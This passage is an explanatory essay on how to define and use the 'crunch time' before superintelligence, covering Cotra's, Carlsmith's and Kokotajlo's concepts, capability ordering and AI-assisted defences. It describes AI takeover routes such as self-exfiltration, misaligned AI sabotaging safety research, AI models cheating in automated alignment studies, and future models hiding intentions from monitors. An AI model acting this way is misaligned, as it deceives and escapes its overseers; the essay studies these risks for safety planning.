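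A writer on the forum LessWrong uses "early crunch time" for a much shorter period, from when a company trains the first AI that could cause a catastrophe if deployed carelessly to when it starts using that AI internally. The writer expects 90% of the real safety work to happen in this period, because until then researchers can test only weak substitutes for the dangerous system. They would be under great pressure to finish, since by the writer's figure each day of testing would cost a billion dollars in lost revenue. It could therefore be worth spending months beforehand on tools and practice to save a few days, or even hours. The writer doesn't say how long the period would last, but presumably doesn't expect years, since saving even hours could matter.

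| Usage | Opening condition | Closing condition | Unit | Stated length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | AI fully or almost fully automates AI research at the leading company | Superintelligence that people cannot control | Levels of AI capability | 6, 12 or 18 months by default |
| Update of Davidson's model | Society wakes up to AI's economic potential | AI could do all the work in the economy | Share of tasks AI could do | 2 to 3 years |
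| "Early crunch time" | A company trains the first AI that could cause a catastrophe | The company starts using it internally | Events at one company | None given |

Applying all three to the invented timeline requires a few more invented dates. Suppose that society wakes up to AI in January 2028 and that AI becomes able to do all the work in the economy in December 2030. Suppose also that the model the company finishes training on 1 July 2030 is the first that could cause a catastrophe, and that staff begin using it on 22 July.

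| Month | Cotra | Update of Davidson's model | "Early crunch time" |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2029 | No | Yes | No |
| July 2030 | Yes | Yes | Yes, for three weeks |
| March 2031 | Yes | No | No |

A foundation that decided to spend its reserve on AI labour "in crunch time" could badly mistime its spending if it used the updated model's definition. It might spend everything by May 2029, ten months before AI takes over AI research. If it still had money in March 2031, it would think crunch time was over, although superintelligence was only six months away.

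The company's safety team has a different problem, because it has three weeks in July 2030 to test a dangerous model before colleagues start using it. Both longer periods include that month, but neither singles out those three weeks. If the July model helped to build a stronger one by November, the team would have to test that one before use as well, even though the LessWrong definition covers only the first.

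Early crunch time could also fall entirely outside Cotra's period. A model finished in 2028 might be able to help an amateur make a pandemic virus. Its developer would have to do the most urgent safety testing two years before AI automated AI research, and a team that had saved its effort for Cotra's crunch time would start too late.

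## Definitions based on what people can still do

Cotra's plan for crunch time works only if AI becomes a great help with safety before it becomes uncontrollable. In 2025 Joe Carlsmith treated the range of capability between those two points as a period in its own right, the useful window. Kokotajlo's point of no return is the time when a group loses most of its influence. Philosophers who write about the "hinge of history" ask when influence is greatest.

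### The useful window

In Carlsmith's definition, AI development is in the useful window when two conditions hold. The most advanced systems must be capable enough to radically improve people's ability to deal with misaligned AI, if developers can get the systems to use those abilities. Given the precautions people have taken, the systems must also have no option for disempowering humanity that has more than a trivial chance of success. An AI might lack such an option because people have secured their computers well, or because it does not pursue goals of its own.

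The window builds on a simple model of AI development from Carlsmith's preceding essay. A developer's capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or used so far, and its safety range extends up to the most powerful AI it could build and use safely. The developer's task is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety research extends the range, better risk assessment shows where it ends, and restraint keeps the developer from exceeding it.

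Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where patches of slime release poison gas if anyone touches them. The explorers have a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, but only a weak flashlight to find it with. They also need the patience to stand still until they have melted the slime ahead of them.

Some AI is safe without being in the useful window. A weak model may be safe to use but too limited to help much. Above the window, in what Carlsmith calls the "spicy zone", AI could disempower humanity, but it might be safe if developers had given it motives that would stop it from trying. People could still use AI for safety research there, but they would be relying on the AI's choices. That reliance would be greater, and more dangerous, with an AI that could take over alone in a dozen easy ways than with one that would need thousands of others to join a difficult plan.

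Better precautions can widen the window. Suppose a model could take over only by copying itself out of its developer's data centre and hiding on badly secured computers elsewhere. If people closed off that route, the same model would be back in the window with its abilities unchanged. AI can help with this work, so people in the window can use it to raise the upper limit. Carlsmith expects, though he isn't certain, that this will stop working at some point before superintelligence, because blocking superhuman plans would take superhuman monitoring.

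Carlsmith defines the window by capability, so its length in calendar time depends on how fast AI improves. Suppose AI would take three years to cross the window at one pace of progress. If automated research makes progress six times as fast, the window lasts six months. If governments then slow progress to a quarter of that faster pace, it lasts two years, and if better precautions also make the range of capabilities it covers 50% wider, it lasts three.

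There may also be no such window, because by the time AI can radically improve safety, it may already be able to disempower humanity, whatever precautions people take. For example, an AI that could find and repair most of the flaws in the world's software could also exploit them. Even if the window exists, developers might pass through it too quickly to benefit, fail to get good safety work out of their models, or not realise that they were in it.

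Someone who expects an empty window will want people to solve alignment themselves during a long halt, as MIRI now proposes. Carlsmith thinks this view carries a heavy burden of proof. AI will do more and more of the work of improving AI, so safety research done by people alone will probably fall behind unless a halt lasts a long time. He doubts that governments will manage a long global pause, and he is fairly optimistic that AI can do alignment research.

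### Saving restraint for the window

Carlsmith sees a case for holding AI back inside the window if people can do so only for a limited time. Waiting until then gives them stronger AI to help with safety research, as it does for a company that can use its lead only once. If they waited beyond the window, they would be working with systems that could disempower humanity.

Suppose governments can hold AI back for two years, and AI in the window makes safety researchers ten times as productive as they were before it. Using both years inside the window gives researchers the equivalent of 20 years of earlier work, while using one of them beforehand gives only 11. A comment on *The checklist*, an essay about what success in AI safety would involve, similarly recommends putting much more effort into buying time once AI can replace human researchers, or nearly can. The commenter would want more than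 three years before developers had to build substantially superhuman AI to remain competitive.

Stopping AI development during the window is also more dangerous than stopping earlier. The models are closer to being able to take over, and perhaps only people's precautions prevent them from doing so. They could also greatly speed up AI research if anyone used them for it.

Carlsmith himself raises the further objection that the total amount of restraint available may not be fixed. Holding back early makes later laws easier to pass, gives governments and companies practice in coordinating, and lets them begin to build the systems they need for enforcement. In the example, using a year of restraint early loses the equivalent of nine years of work. The practice would make up for that loss if it let governments hold back about eleven months longer inside the window.

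Practice could also determine whether governments manage to stop at all. If an unpractised coalition had only a 50% chance of stopping in time, saving both years for the window would yield an expected 10 years' worth of work. If using one year early raised the chance of stopping for the other to 90%, the expected total would be the same. Carlsmith says that people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races towards danger while promising to stop at the last moment. He finds no decisive argument for concentrating restraint in the window, but considers it a possibility to bear in mind.

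### Capability is not one quantity

Carlsmith's toy model treats capability as a single quantity. A commenter on his essay objected to this but accepted it as a simplification for a toy model. Carlsmith had already acknowledged in a footnote that capability has many dimensions, and he thinks the model extends naturally to them. In the extended model, developers would have to avoid unsafe regions of capability instead of stopping below a single threshold.

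That works as a general picture, but it makes the window harder to use as an instruction. Of two models that experts consider equally advanced, one might be superb at designing experiments but poor at hacking and persuasion, so it may well be in the window. The other might have the opposite strengths, and could be dangerous while helping very little with safety. So a government that wanted to hold AI inside the window would have to say which skills it meant. Carlsmith also says that different kinds of safety work may have different windows, since AI might be able to help countries reach agreements before it can do alignment research.

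The commenter had more serious doubts about the safety range. A company that did everything right might be able to use a fairly powerful model safely, but the commenter thought no company with more than about ten people had ever done everything right in a new field. The range for a real company, with its usual mistakes and internal confusion, could be far lower. Companies also differ, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. Carlsmith replied that he had tried more complicated versions and preferred the simple one.

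A single system able to disempower humanity is enough to break the window's second condition. Even if a careful company kept all its models below the upper limit, the world would leave the window once a rival's model exceeded that limit.

### The point of no return

In an October 2020 post, Kokotajlo described a mistake he often encountered in conversations about careers. People planned around the date when AI would take over, which they pictured as AI having firm political control of the world. He argued that they should plan around the last date on which they could still do something about a takeover, which might come years earlier.

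In one scenario, a superhuman AGI exists but its developer still keeps it confined, and nobody knows how to align it. Other groups will soon build their own, and there is too little time to convince them of the danger. They will release an unaligned system that people could oppose only with another unaligned system. The released system might take years to conquer the world, but nobody could still change the outcome.

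The other two examples do not require superhuman AI. In one, many limited systems might spread through the economy and earn so much money that political opposition blocked any attempt to slow AI, while safety research fell further behind. In the other, AI might become very good at persuasion and little else, and public debate might become so partisan that no company or government would take the risks seriously. The people worried about AI might also fall out with one another or become worse at finding the truth. In the invented timeline, any of this could happen before March 2030, so a group could pass its point of no return before AI had automated AI research.

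Kokotajlo later added that things other than AI could also end a group's influence. For example, someone deciding whether to go to graduate school should also consider how soon a nuclear war or a pandemic might make the plan useless.

Another post, *AI timelines and points of no return*, distinguishes a hard point of no return, when AI can prevent people from switching it off, from a soft one, when people could switch it off but will not. They might not do so because they depend on it too much in the economy, the armed forces or their personal relationships. According to the post, the soft point will probably come first and be about as hard to reverse.

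A commenter objected that political will comes and goes. If AI caused mass unemployment, for example, voters might elect a government that wanted to stop it. The author answered that the soft point comes only when AI has captured institutions so completely that nobody is left with an independent will to govern. This answer justifies calling it a point of no return but makes it very hard to recognise. A parliament that refuses to regulate AI this year may change its mind after the next election, or it may never be able to, and its refusal looks the same in both cases.

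### The ball and the net

One commenter on Kokotajlo's post objected that a point of no return exists only relative to some means of intervening. The commenter gave the example of catching a falling ball in a net before it hits the ground. The net can stop the ball only if the ball's momentum is below some limit.

A 1 kg ball that falls from rest gains 9.8 kg·m/s of momentum every second. A net that can stop 49 kg·m/s therefore works for the first 5 seconds, and a net twice as strong works for 10. If the ball falls from 500 metres and we ignore air resistance, the weaker net stops being enough while the ball is still almost 380 metres up, and the stronger one when it is 10 metres from the ground. The ball falls the same way in both cases, but the point of no return depends on the net, so we can't work it out first and then use it to decide which net to buy.

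In AI, how long a group can still make a difference depends on what power it has. Researchers who can only publish papers might run out of useful things to do in 2029, while a government that can close data centres might still have options in 2031. If the researchers spent two years gaining the government's trust, they might also have options until that later date. A group that estimates its remaining time without considering what power it could gain may give up too early.

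Kokotajlo agreed, and said his post had always been about how much influence a particular "we", which could be a group or even one person, has now. The critic still objected that influence in the real world is so complicated that there is probably no single date to find. On that view, anyone pessimistic about alignment should think that most of the chance to prevent disaster has already gone. The critic's examples of when some of it was lost were the founding of OpenAI, the mathematician Norbert Wiener's decision not to drop everything and work on alignment in 1960, and the ancient Greeks' failure to discover natural selection.

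Kokotajlo replied that his definition excludes this. He measures the loss against the influence a group has today, so the point of no return is when the group has lost most of that influence, regardless of how much it had five years ago.

Under that reply, a group whose influence declines at a steady rate would, oddly, always be the same number of years from its point of no return. Suppose the group's influence halves every year, and most of it counts as gone when 10% of the current level is left, which takes about 3.3 years. At the start of 2027, the group would put its point of no return in spring 2030, but at the start of 2029 it would put it in spring 2032. The 3.3-year figure would still help with planning, since a five-year project would produce results when the group had only about 3% of its present influence. If a single event removed most of the group's influence, however, the date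 would be the same whenever the group calculated it.

### The hinge of history

A group can also gain influence over time. Another commenter on Kokotajlo's post pointed out that people today are trying to shape outcomes they cannot foresee, and may later know enough to really help. Planners therefore also need to know when a given amount of effort would do the most good.

Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that we live "during the hinge of history", and in the same passage called the coming centuries humanity's most dangerous and decisive period. He hardly argued for this in print. The philosopher William MacAskill made the idea precise in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), where he defined how influential a time is by how much good someone could expect to do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, instead of investing it for later. In an earlier version, *Are we living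 at the most influential time in history?* (2019), he asked readers to imagine giving extra money to an altruist who cared about the long-term future and had to spend it on direct work, and to choose the period in which they would want that person to live.

A time of high risk is not necessarily influential in this sense, because people may be unable to reduce the risk. Suppose the chance of extinction in one decade is 30%, but nobody understands the danger, and a billion dollars lowers the chance by only 0.01 percentage points. In another decade the chance is 3%, and a billion dollars lowers it by 1 percentage point. If the future at stake is equally valuable in both, the money does a hundred times as much good in the safer decade. MacAskill says a high risk nobody could reduce would interest historians but would not help anyone decide what to do.

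Influence depends on knowledge as much as opportunity. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who could have changed the future of humanity but could not have known it. He calls that person's time pivotal but not influential. By contrast, someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have kept him out of politics would have been highly influential, even if they did nothing. Influence also differs between people at the same time, because a poor farmer may lack opportunities that a rich foundation has.

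Ignorance can be a reason to wait. Suppose a foundation has a 60% chance of choosing the right project today, and its successors would have an 80% chance. If the right project is worth one unit of good and the wrong one is worth nothing, the foundation should be willing to give up as much as 0.2 units to let its successors choose.

In the invented timeline, the risk of losing control of AI may be greatest in the weeks before September 2031. A foundation that lost access to the best models in July 2030 could do little with its money by then, so its most influential month probably came more than a year earlier. Fast progress may reduce influence even for people who keep their access. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* suggests that altruists may have less influence when the economy is growing quickly, because rapid change makes it harder to plan. An intelligence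 explosion would be an extreme case of rapid change.

A time can also be influential when the risk of extinction is low. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that people can substantially affect the long-term future in other ways, such as by influencing which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in. Someone who tracked only extinction risk could miss a year in which a few people settled who would hold power for centuries.

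### Whether this is the most influential time

MacAskill thinks it quite unlikely that people alive today are among the most influential who will ever live. If a hundred trillion people are still to come, the chance that a randomly chosen person is among the million most influential is one in a hundred million. To raise that to one in ten, we would need evidence about ten million times more likely if the claim were true than if it were false. He estimates that the factor is about three for a well-run medical trial that just reaches the usual standard of statistical significance, and the case for the claim rests on informal arguments.

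MacAskill is also suspicious of the claim that we live at the most important time ever. He thinks it more likely that we have reasoned badly, just as a pack of cards dealt in perfect order probably wasn't shuffled. People's influence has also grown with their knowledge. A well-educated European in 1600 did not know about most of the threats to humanity's future and would have done better to pass their money on to us. MacAskill expects influence to keep growing in this way, which is a reason for us to pass money on too.

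The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, replied that Parfit, unlike MacAskill, was describing a time when civilisation's survival is in doubt. MacAskill's version of the claim assumes that civilisation will survive and spread to the stars, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to work on preventing extinction.

If there is a 10% chance that the 7.7 billion people alive today are the last, the starting probability that any given one of them is among the million most influential people from now on is at least 10% of one in 7,700, or one in 77,000. For a future of a trillion trillion people, MacAskill's method gives one in a million trillion, which is more than ten trillion times smaller. One in 77,000 is still low, but overcoming it would take much less evidence.

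Mogensen also doubts that a clear line separates spending from investing. MacAskill counts recruiting altruists as investment, but he seems to count spreading lasting values as direct work. Training safety researchers who will be ready in 2030 could count as either. If everything done for the distant future were investment, people who care most about that future would have nothing to count as direct spending.

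Most of this dispute matters little to someone deciding whether to act in 2027 or 2031. MacAskill accepts that the decision should depend on how our influence compares with that of people to whom we can pass resources, and he thinks the centuries ahead are likely to include better opportunities than today's. That comparison changes if AI may soon bring a point of no return. A foundation can leave money to its successors in 2100, but the money will do little to reduce AI risk if nobody can influence AI by then.

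The returns from waiting are also much smaller over a few years. At 5% a year after inflation, money grows about 17,000-fold in two centuries, which is a large part of MacAskill's case for patience, but only 22% in four years. A foundation that holds its money until 2031 therefore needs a better reason than the interest, such as a plan to spend it on AI labour during crunch time.

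## Which capabilities matter most within the period

A foundation with such a plan needs to know what AI labour will be able to do by then. That depends on which skills AI has gained and in what order.

### Three kinds of capability

In Cotra's account, automated AI research defines the period because it makes every other capability arrive sooner. Some of those capabilities are dangerous. AI that can break into computer systems, design a virus or manipulate people could let a small group do harm that once took a state, and a misaligned AI could use the same skills for its own ends. Other capabilities are protective and help people get through the period.

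Forethought, the research organisation where MacAskill and Davidson work, lists protective tools in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025). Some would help people see what is coming, and others would help them agree on a response. The rest each deal with a particular risk, for example by automating alignment research or screening for dangerous viruses.

A single skill, such as finding flaws in software, can be both dangerous and protective. Forethought's *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) considers how AI will first matter, because early changes affect how well people can deal with later ones. For example, a government that already relies on good AI forecasts is better placed to handle faster AI research than one whose voters have spent two years reading AI-generated propaganda.

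### Capability ordering

Capability ordering refers to which of two capabilities arrives first, especially whether a dangerous capability arrives before the one that protects against it. Forethought argues that when AI is progressing fast, capabilities can change greatly within a few months, so even a small speed-up to one can change which comes first.

Suppose a dangerous capability arrives in month 14 of an 18-month crunch time, and the defence against it arrives in month 17. The world is exposed for three months. If people speed up the defence by four months, it arrives in month 13, a month before the danger. If progress were ten times slower, the gap would be 30 months, and the same four-month speed-up would still leave the world exposed for 26 months.

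People can bring a tool into use sooner without waiting for better models. They can collect the data it will learn from, such as records of bad decisions or researchers' working notes, and write tests that automatically score its performance. They can build the software that lets a general model do a particular job, which may be worth doing even if the next model makes it obsolete a few months later. They can also persuade whoever controls the chips to allocate some to the tool, and prepare its future users to adopt it quickly.

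One objection is that companies will build any valuable tool anyway. Forethought accepts that outsiders might speed up the most obviously profitable tools by only weeks or a few months. It expects larger gains, perhaps of years, for tools that few customers would pay for or that are hard to imagine in advance. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) considers a subtler objection, that when a foundation pays for a tool, the company that would have built it does something else instead. Forethought replies that markets may take a year or two to adjust, and that a temporary lead is enough if it comes at the right moment. In the example, the defence needs its lead only around month 14.

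Helpful tools might also speed up AI in general. A negotiation tool would probably have a tiny effect, since it may attract some investment to AI but also takes talented people away from improving models. Automating research in one field is riskier, because the methods may carry over to AI research. Forethought would weigh any such speed-up against the benefit of having the tool sooner. The table shows how this speed-up, or a delay in using the defence, would change the example.

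| Case | Danger arrives | Defence in use | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | Month 14 | Month 17 | 3 months exposed |
| Defence comes 4 months sooner | Month 14 | Month 13 | 1 month of protection |
| The same, but the work also brings the danger forward by 2 months | Month 12 | Month 13 | 1 month exposed |
| Defence comes 4 months sooner but takes 3 months to install | Month 14 | Month 16 | 2 months exposed |

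In the third case, the exposure is still shorter than if nobody had intervened. But if superintelligence also arrives two months sooner, people who think alignment needs every available month could reasonably reject the intervention.

Delaying the danger by four months would also reverse the order. Forethought prefers speeding up defences because one group can build a tool alone, whereas a delay fails if anyone able to build the dangerous capability does so. It suggests that around 30% of the people working to reduce existential risk should already be focusing on such tools, but this figure is a judgement for which it gives no calculation.

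### When AI is good only at AI research

In the worst ordering Cotra described to 80,000 Hours, AI is superb at AI research and poor at everything else, including safety research. It might, for instance, only be able to find ways for later models to learn from fewer examples. People would know that crunch time had begun and that they had six months left, but would have no AI they could use to protect themselves.

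Wiblin objected that such a narrow system could hardly take over the world. Cotra agreed that the danger would come at the last stage. She compared such systems to AlphaFold, which is very good at predicting how proteins fold but has no wider awareness. A search by systems like that could find a training method that very quickly produces a general superintelligence.

Her main answer to unlucky orderings is again to have automated researchers develop the missing capabilities. This is likely to be easiest where success shows quickly. Developers can train AI on millions of coding attempts because they can check each one by running the code. A plan that takes a year and involves thousands of people gives far less to learn from. To train an AI to negotiate well, automated researchers would need records of negotiations and some way to score them, and people can start preparing both now.

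Cotra expects AI to be worse at tasks that are less like machine-learning research and software engineering. Much of safety research is similar to these, and her friends who do it already get large speed-ups from AI. AI helped her much less with her own work, which included deciding on grants. AI may also be late to become good at moral philosophy, negotiation and policy design. If all the protective skills arrive much later than skill at AI research, which Carlsmith calls "uneven capability arrival", safety work falls behind from the start.

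### Automated alignment research

Carlsmith considers alignment research the most important work to automate, since people working alone would probably fall behind AI that improves AI. In his next essay, he proposes aiming for AI that can safely do all the intellectual work of alignment research at least as well as the best human experts. He calls this an "alignment MVP", for minimum viable product. An aligned superintelligence would meet that description, so an alignment MVP can't be harder to build than one. If people could align a superintelligence unaided, they could therefore also build an MVP and use it to speed up the remaining work. They might be able to build an MVP even if aligning a superintelligence unaided were too hard. An MVP's task would also be more modest than that of MIRI's minimal aligned AGI, which would have to end the acute risk period.

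The MVP is the better target on this argument, but it may be out of reach. One obstacle is that people must be able to tell good alignment research from bad, both to train the AI and to trust its results. Carlsmith thinks this is easiest when a number measures success, such as how often a model deceives its users. Experimental research is harder to judge, but scientists have a good record of judging it because wrong theories make predictions that fail. He worries most about conceptual work, such as deciding whether an overall argument for a system's safety holds up. People can judge that work only by thinking and arguing, and philosophers have argued about some questions for centuries. He proposes automating experimental research first, then using it to test ways of checking conceptual work.

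Anthropic has tried to automate the easiest part of alignment research. In April 2026, nine copies of its model Claude looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, much as people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. Each method was scored by how much it closed the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's full ability. In Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers*, two human researchers closed 23% of the gap in seven days, and Claude reached 97% after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, write that alignment has far more promising ideas than people to pursue them, so cheap labour of this kind could matter a lot. But the gain vanished on a production model, according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment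 task*.

Later results carried over better to new tests. In August, Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reported that Claude had reduced ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and flattery, and that its best methods also worked on tests it had never seen. On deception, Claude closed an average of 85% of the gap to a perfect score, compared with 20% for methods proposed by six experienced safety researchers. This comparison favours Claude because the researchers could not revise their methods after seeing results. Claude Sonnet 5 then spent 60 hours on an early version of a stronger model, Opus 4.8, and closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had Anthropic's full alignment training, reached 72%.

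This is good evidence that AI can already reduce model faults that people know how to measure. It provides little evidence on whether AI can do conceptual work, or fix faults so rare or new that nobody has written a test for them.

A misaligned AI might also do the work badly on purpose. In the August study, another Claude model read about 1,600 transcripts of the research and found attempts to cheat in 39 of them (2.4%). Anthropic believes it caught most of the cheating because the model doing the research still tends to reveal its intentions in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not. Cheating for a better score is easier to look for than sabotage by an AI that wants safety research to fail and has planned how to hide it.

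Carlsmith sees several ways to get useful research despite this danger. The first AIs capable of such research may not be plotting anything, especially if each does short tasks and has no long-term goals of its own. If they are plotting, people may be able to detect it and train it away. As a temporary measure, people could also use AIs they distrust for work they can check thoroughly, which again favours experimental research over conceptual research. He calls this last option very dangerous and would first look for another plan, such as holding AI back.

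### Defence against cyberattacks

AI can protect computer systems by finding and repairing flaws before attackers find them. Carlsmith thinks AI could radically improve security everywhere if it could also prove mathematically that enough of the world's code is secure. It would then be harder for a misaligned AI to escape from its developer or take over other people's computers.

More than 100 companies warned in an open letter in August 2026 that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). The companies also saw an opportunity, which they called the "defenders' window" (quoted in Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve*, 2026). AI now gives defenders new ways to fix weaknesses that have accumulated for years.

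Five days after the letter, OpenAI said its Astra model had reached a "critical" level of cyber capability. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reported that the company would at first limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. This gives those testers a head start over attackers, but a hospital that isn't among them has to wait for someone else to find and fix the flaws in its systems.

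### Weaknesses in encryption, December 2026

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They made the discoveries while testing unreleased models, reported them to the US government and withheld their methods. They also decided to switch their own systems to newer standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now.

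The newer standards, known as post-quantum cryptography, rely on different mathematics and do not have the same weaknesses. Cryptographers developed them before the danger from AI arose, to protect against quantum computers, which most people expected to become a threat in the 2030s.

In July the cryptographer Matthew Green wrote that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already moving to new methods and AI could test them before everyone depended on them (quoted in Willison, 2026). That month, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a proposed post-quantum method for digital signatures, but doesn't affect any system in use. On 30 November Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on some post-quantum cryptography. Gongora notes in *Digital security* that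 the attack would require a quantum computer far more powerful than any that exists.

Most of the remaining exposure comes from slow adoption of post-quantum encryption. Britain's cyber security agency, the NCSC, wants organisations to complete the highest-priority work by January 2031 and the rest by 2035. About 70% of British internet traffic is already protected, according to CNA's *Britain urges firms to take action on AI encryption threat*, but the internal networks of large organisations are harder to protect. In LBC's *UK public transport network 'at risk'*, the agency's technology chief compares the task to fixing the Y2K bug, which required engineers to update systems worldwide before 2000. Gongora, whose colleague develops post-quantum encryption, says organisations accept that they must switch but ask whether it could wait a few more years.

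If another group discovers the same weaknesses in December 2027 and uses them, OpenAI and Anthropic will have been safe for at least five months, provided they keep to their plan. A British railway that only just meets the January 2031 target would be exposed for about three years.

Switching encryption before the attack becomes possible may still be too late for information that must stay secret for a long time. The US National Security Agency says adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to read later, according to CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses*. If someone copies a medical record in 2026 and can decrypt it in 2028, the hospital's switch in 2027 does not protect it.

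The two companies are also delaying the danger by withholding their methods, but nobody knows for how long. Their statement cites the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The American and British governments say the threat is not immediate.

### Defence against pandemics

AI could help stop someone from making a dangerous virus by improving the screening of orders for genetic material. If a virus spreads anyway, AI could detect the outbreak sooner, design tests and vaccines, and give each person advice based on their contacts. Early detection is especially valuable because outbreaks grow exponentially. If cases double every four days, health officials who notice an outbreak twelve days sooner face an eighth as many cases.

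In biology, AI capabilities could easily arrive in a dangerous order. Scientists already use AI to design viruses for medical purposes, and others could misuse the same methods. Wiblin worried that a specialised virus-design model might arrive before AI that understands medicine and society well enough to work out countermeasures.

Physical defences also take a long time to build, even with AI's help. Suppose people need three months to design a better mask and eighteen months to build the factories for it. AI that does the design in a week shortens the project from twenty-one months to a little over eighteen, still longer than Cotra's crunch time. Robots might eventually speed up the building, but Cotra would not rely on that. She thinks people should concentrate now on whatever AI will be worst at when the danger comes. A foundation could reasonably pay for the factories today and leave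 much of the design work until AI can do it cheaply.

Wiblin also suggested that AI's help would be easier to trust in biodefence than in alignment research. Cotra disagreed, because a misaligned AI that might later want to threaten people with a biological weapon would also have a reason to do biodefence badly.

### Forecasting and judgement

Better forecasts would give people more time to prepare for each new danger, and better advice could stop a leader from making a catastrophic mistake in a crisis. Forethought's *Design sketches* (2026) describes tools that would let people type in a question about the future and get an estimate as good as those of the best human forecasters, or explore the likely consequences of a decision before making it.

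AI might learn to forecast fairly early, because forecasts give clear feedback. Developers can compare thousands of predictions with what happened, and outsiders can check the same record before trusting the system. Forethought adds that rivals who trusted the same forecaster might come to share expectations, which would make it easier to agree. Good forecasts would also directly help Cotra's plan for steady progress over ten years, which depends on predicting how dangerous the next generation of AI will be.

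A good forecasting record is also weakest as evidence on that kind of question. People can soon check a system's forecasts of next month's elections or prices, but nobody can score its forecast of whether a model two generations away could take over until it is too late to use the answer. Its developers would have to judge whether skill at ordinary questions carries over to unprecedented ones. Cotra points out that a misaligned AI would also have a motive to give bad advice on this question, because people who reasoned better might realise that it was misaligned.

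AI's ability to persuade people is also a danger. Carlsmith suggests tools that detect and block AI's attempts to manipulate people, and Forethought suggests AI that checks facts and rates how truthful other systems are. Such tools work only if people trust them, but anyone who gained control of an assistant that millions of people trust could use it to manipulate them effectively.

### Negotiation and treaty verification

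Negotiators often miss agreements that everyone would prefer, particularly when there are many parties and little time. If ten governments disagree about five issues with four possible outcomes each, there are 1,024 possible packages. Diplomats might discuss a dozen of them, while AI could estimate every government's view of all 1,024. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* adds that a secure enough AI could act as a trusted intermediary, using information that governments would not show one another.

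The same ability could help with verification. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, for example, inspectors would monitor data centres that hold commercial and military secrets. An AI inspector could examine everything, report only whether a forbidden training run had taken place, and keep no copy of what it saw. Two governments that each wanted to slow down only if the other did could then agree without exposing those secrets. Both would have to be sure that nobody had tampered with the inspector and that it had no goals of its own, so this use depends partly on progress in alignment.

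Forethought warns that coordination tools could help small cliques gain power and keep it at everyone else's expense. Three companies that could negotiate a binding agreement in an afternoon might divide up a market, or control of a government, before a legislature had met to discuss it. Tools for making binding commitments could also lead groups to race to make credible threats against one another, or let humanity commit itself permanently to a choice it later regrets. One partial safeguard is to give legislatures, courts and smaller countries these tools as early as companies get them.

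People will still need time to ratify a treaty and to get used to the idea of one. Cotra thinks it takes years before officials would naturally consider a proposal such as a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI. People can work on familiarizing officials with such proposals now, whether or not AI ever becomes a good negotiator.

### Who directs the AI labour

All these tools need AI labour. Cotra is fairly optimistic about using early AI to manage the risks from later AI, but she thinks that if this fails, it will most likely be because companies did not redirect enough AI labour to it. Their safety plans include this use of AI, but when she spoke they had not committed any set amount of labour to it. A company under pressure from rivals would be tempted to use nearly all its AI labour to build better models or products that people will pay for. A leader who wanted power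 could use that labour to build a decisive advantage.

A small shift could be enough for some tools. Suppose the defence in the earlier example takes 1,700 months of AI work, and a company has assigned it 100 of its 100,000 AI workers, who finish it in month 17. If the work divides evenly, which is a crude assumption, about 31 more workers would finish it in month 13. The gain would be smaller for work that has to happen in sequence, and a company with dozens of such projects would have to move many more workers.

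Wiblin suggested that companies could each agree to spend half their computing on safety, so that none would fall behind the others. Cotra replied that such a contract would probably run into antitrust law, though Wiblin thought governments might make an exception. A legal requirement would also be difficult, because regulators would have to decide what counts as safety research and check what each team was doing. Cotra doubts that regulators have the technical staff for this.

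Outsiders such as foundations can direct AI labour only if they can buy it. Cotra is unsure how long companies will keep selling their best models once crunch time begins, because a feedback loop could widen the gaps between companies. If capability doubles every six months, a three-month lead makes a company's models about 1.4 times as capable as its rival's. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes them eight times as capable, and the company has much less reason to sell them. If it did sell, it might charge as much as it could gain by using the same chips to train its next model.

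Owning chips protects a foundation against high prices, but the foundation would still need permission to run the latest models on them. Safety restrictions like OpenAI's could deny access even to buyers who can pay. A foundation that plans to fund cyber or biological defence therefore has good reason to negotiate access for its grantees in advance.

Government agencies may have access to AI and still be unable to use it. Cotra worries that rules on adopting software will leave regulators with the equivalent of horse-drawn carriages while the companies they regulate drive fast cars. Removing those obstacles takes time, and if an agency waits until crunch time to start, its approval process may last longer than the period itself.

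## How long the period would last

Cotra guessed the length of crunch time, but other forecasters have tried to calculate how long the period would last, using one of two methods. Some start when AI has automated AI research and work out how fast the feedback loop would then run. Others start earlier, estimate how much more powerful AI must become before it can do all the work in the economy, and divide that by the yearly rate of improvement.

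### A simple model of the feedback loop

Suppose AI does all of a company's research and the company gets no more chips. Better software still lets the company run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, on the chips it has. Let *S* be the level of the software, measured so that doubling *S* doubles the research the AI completes each month. Let *R* be the total research that people and AI have done so far. The model assumes that *S* = *R*<sup>*r*</sup> and that *R* grows at a rate proportional to *S*.

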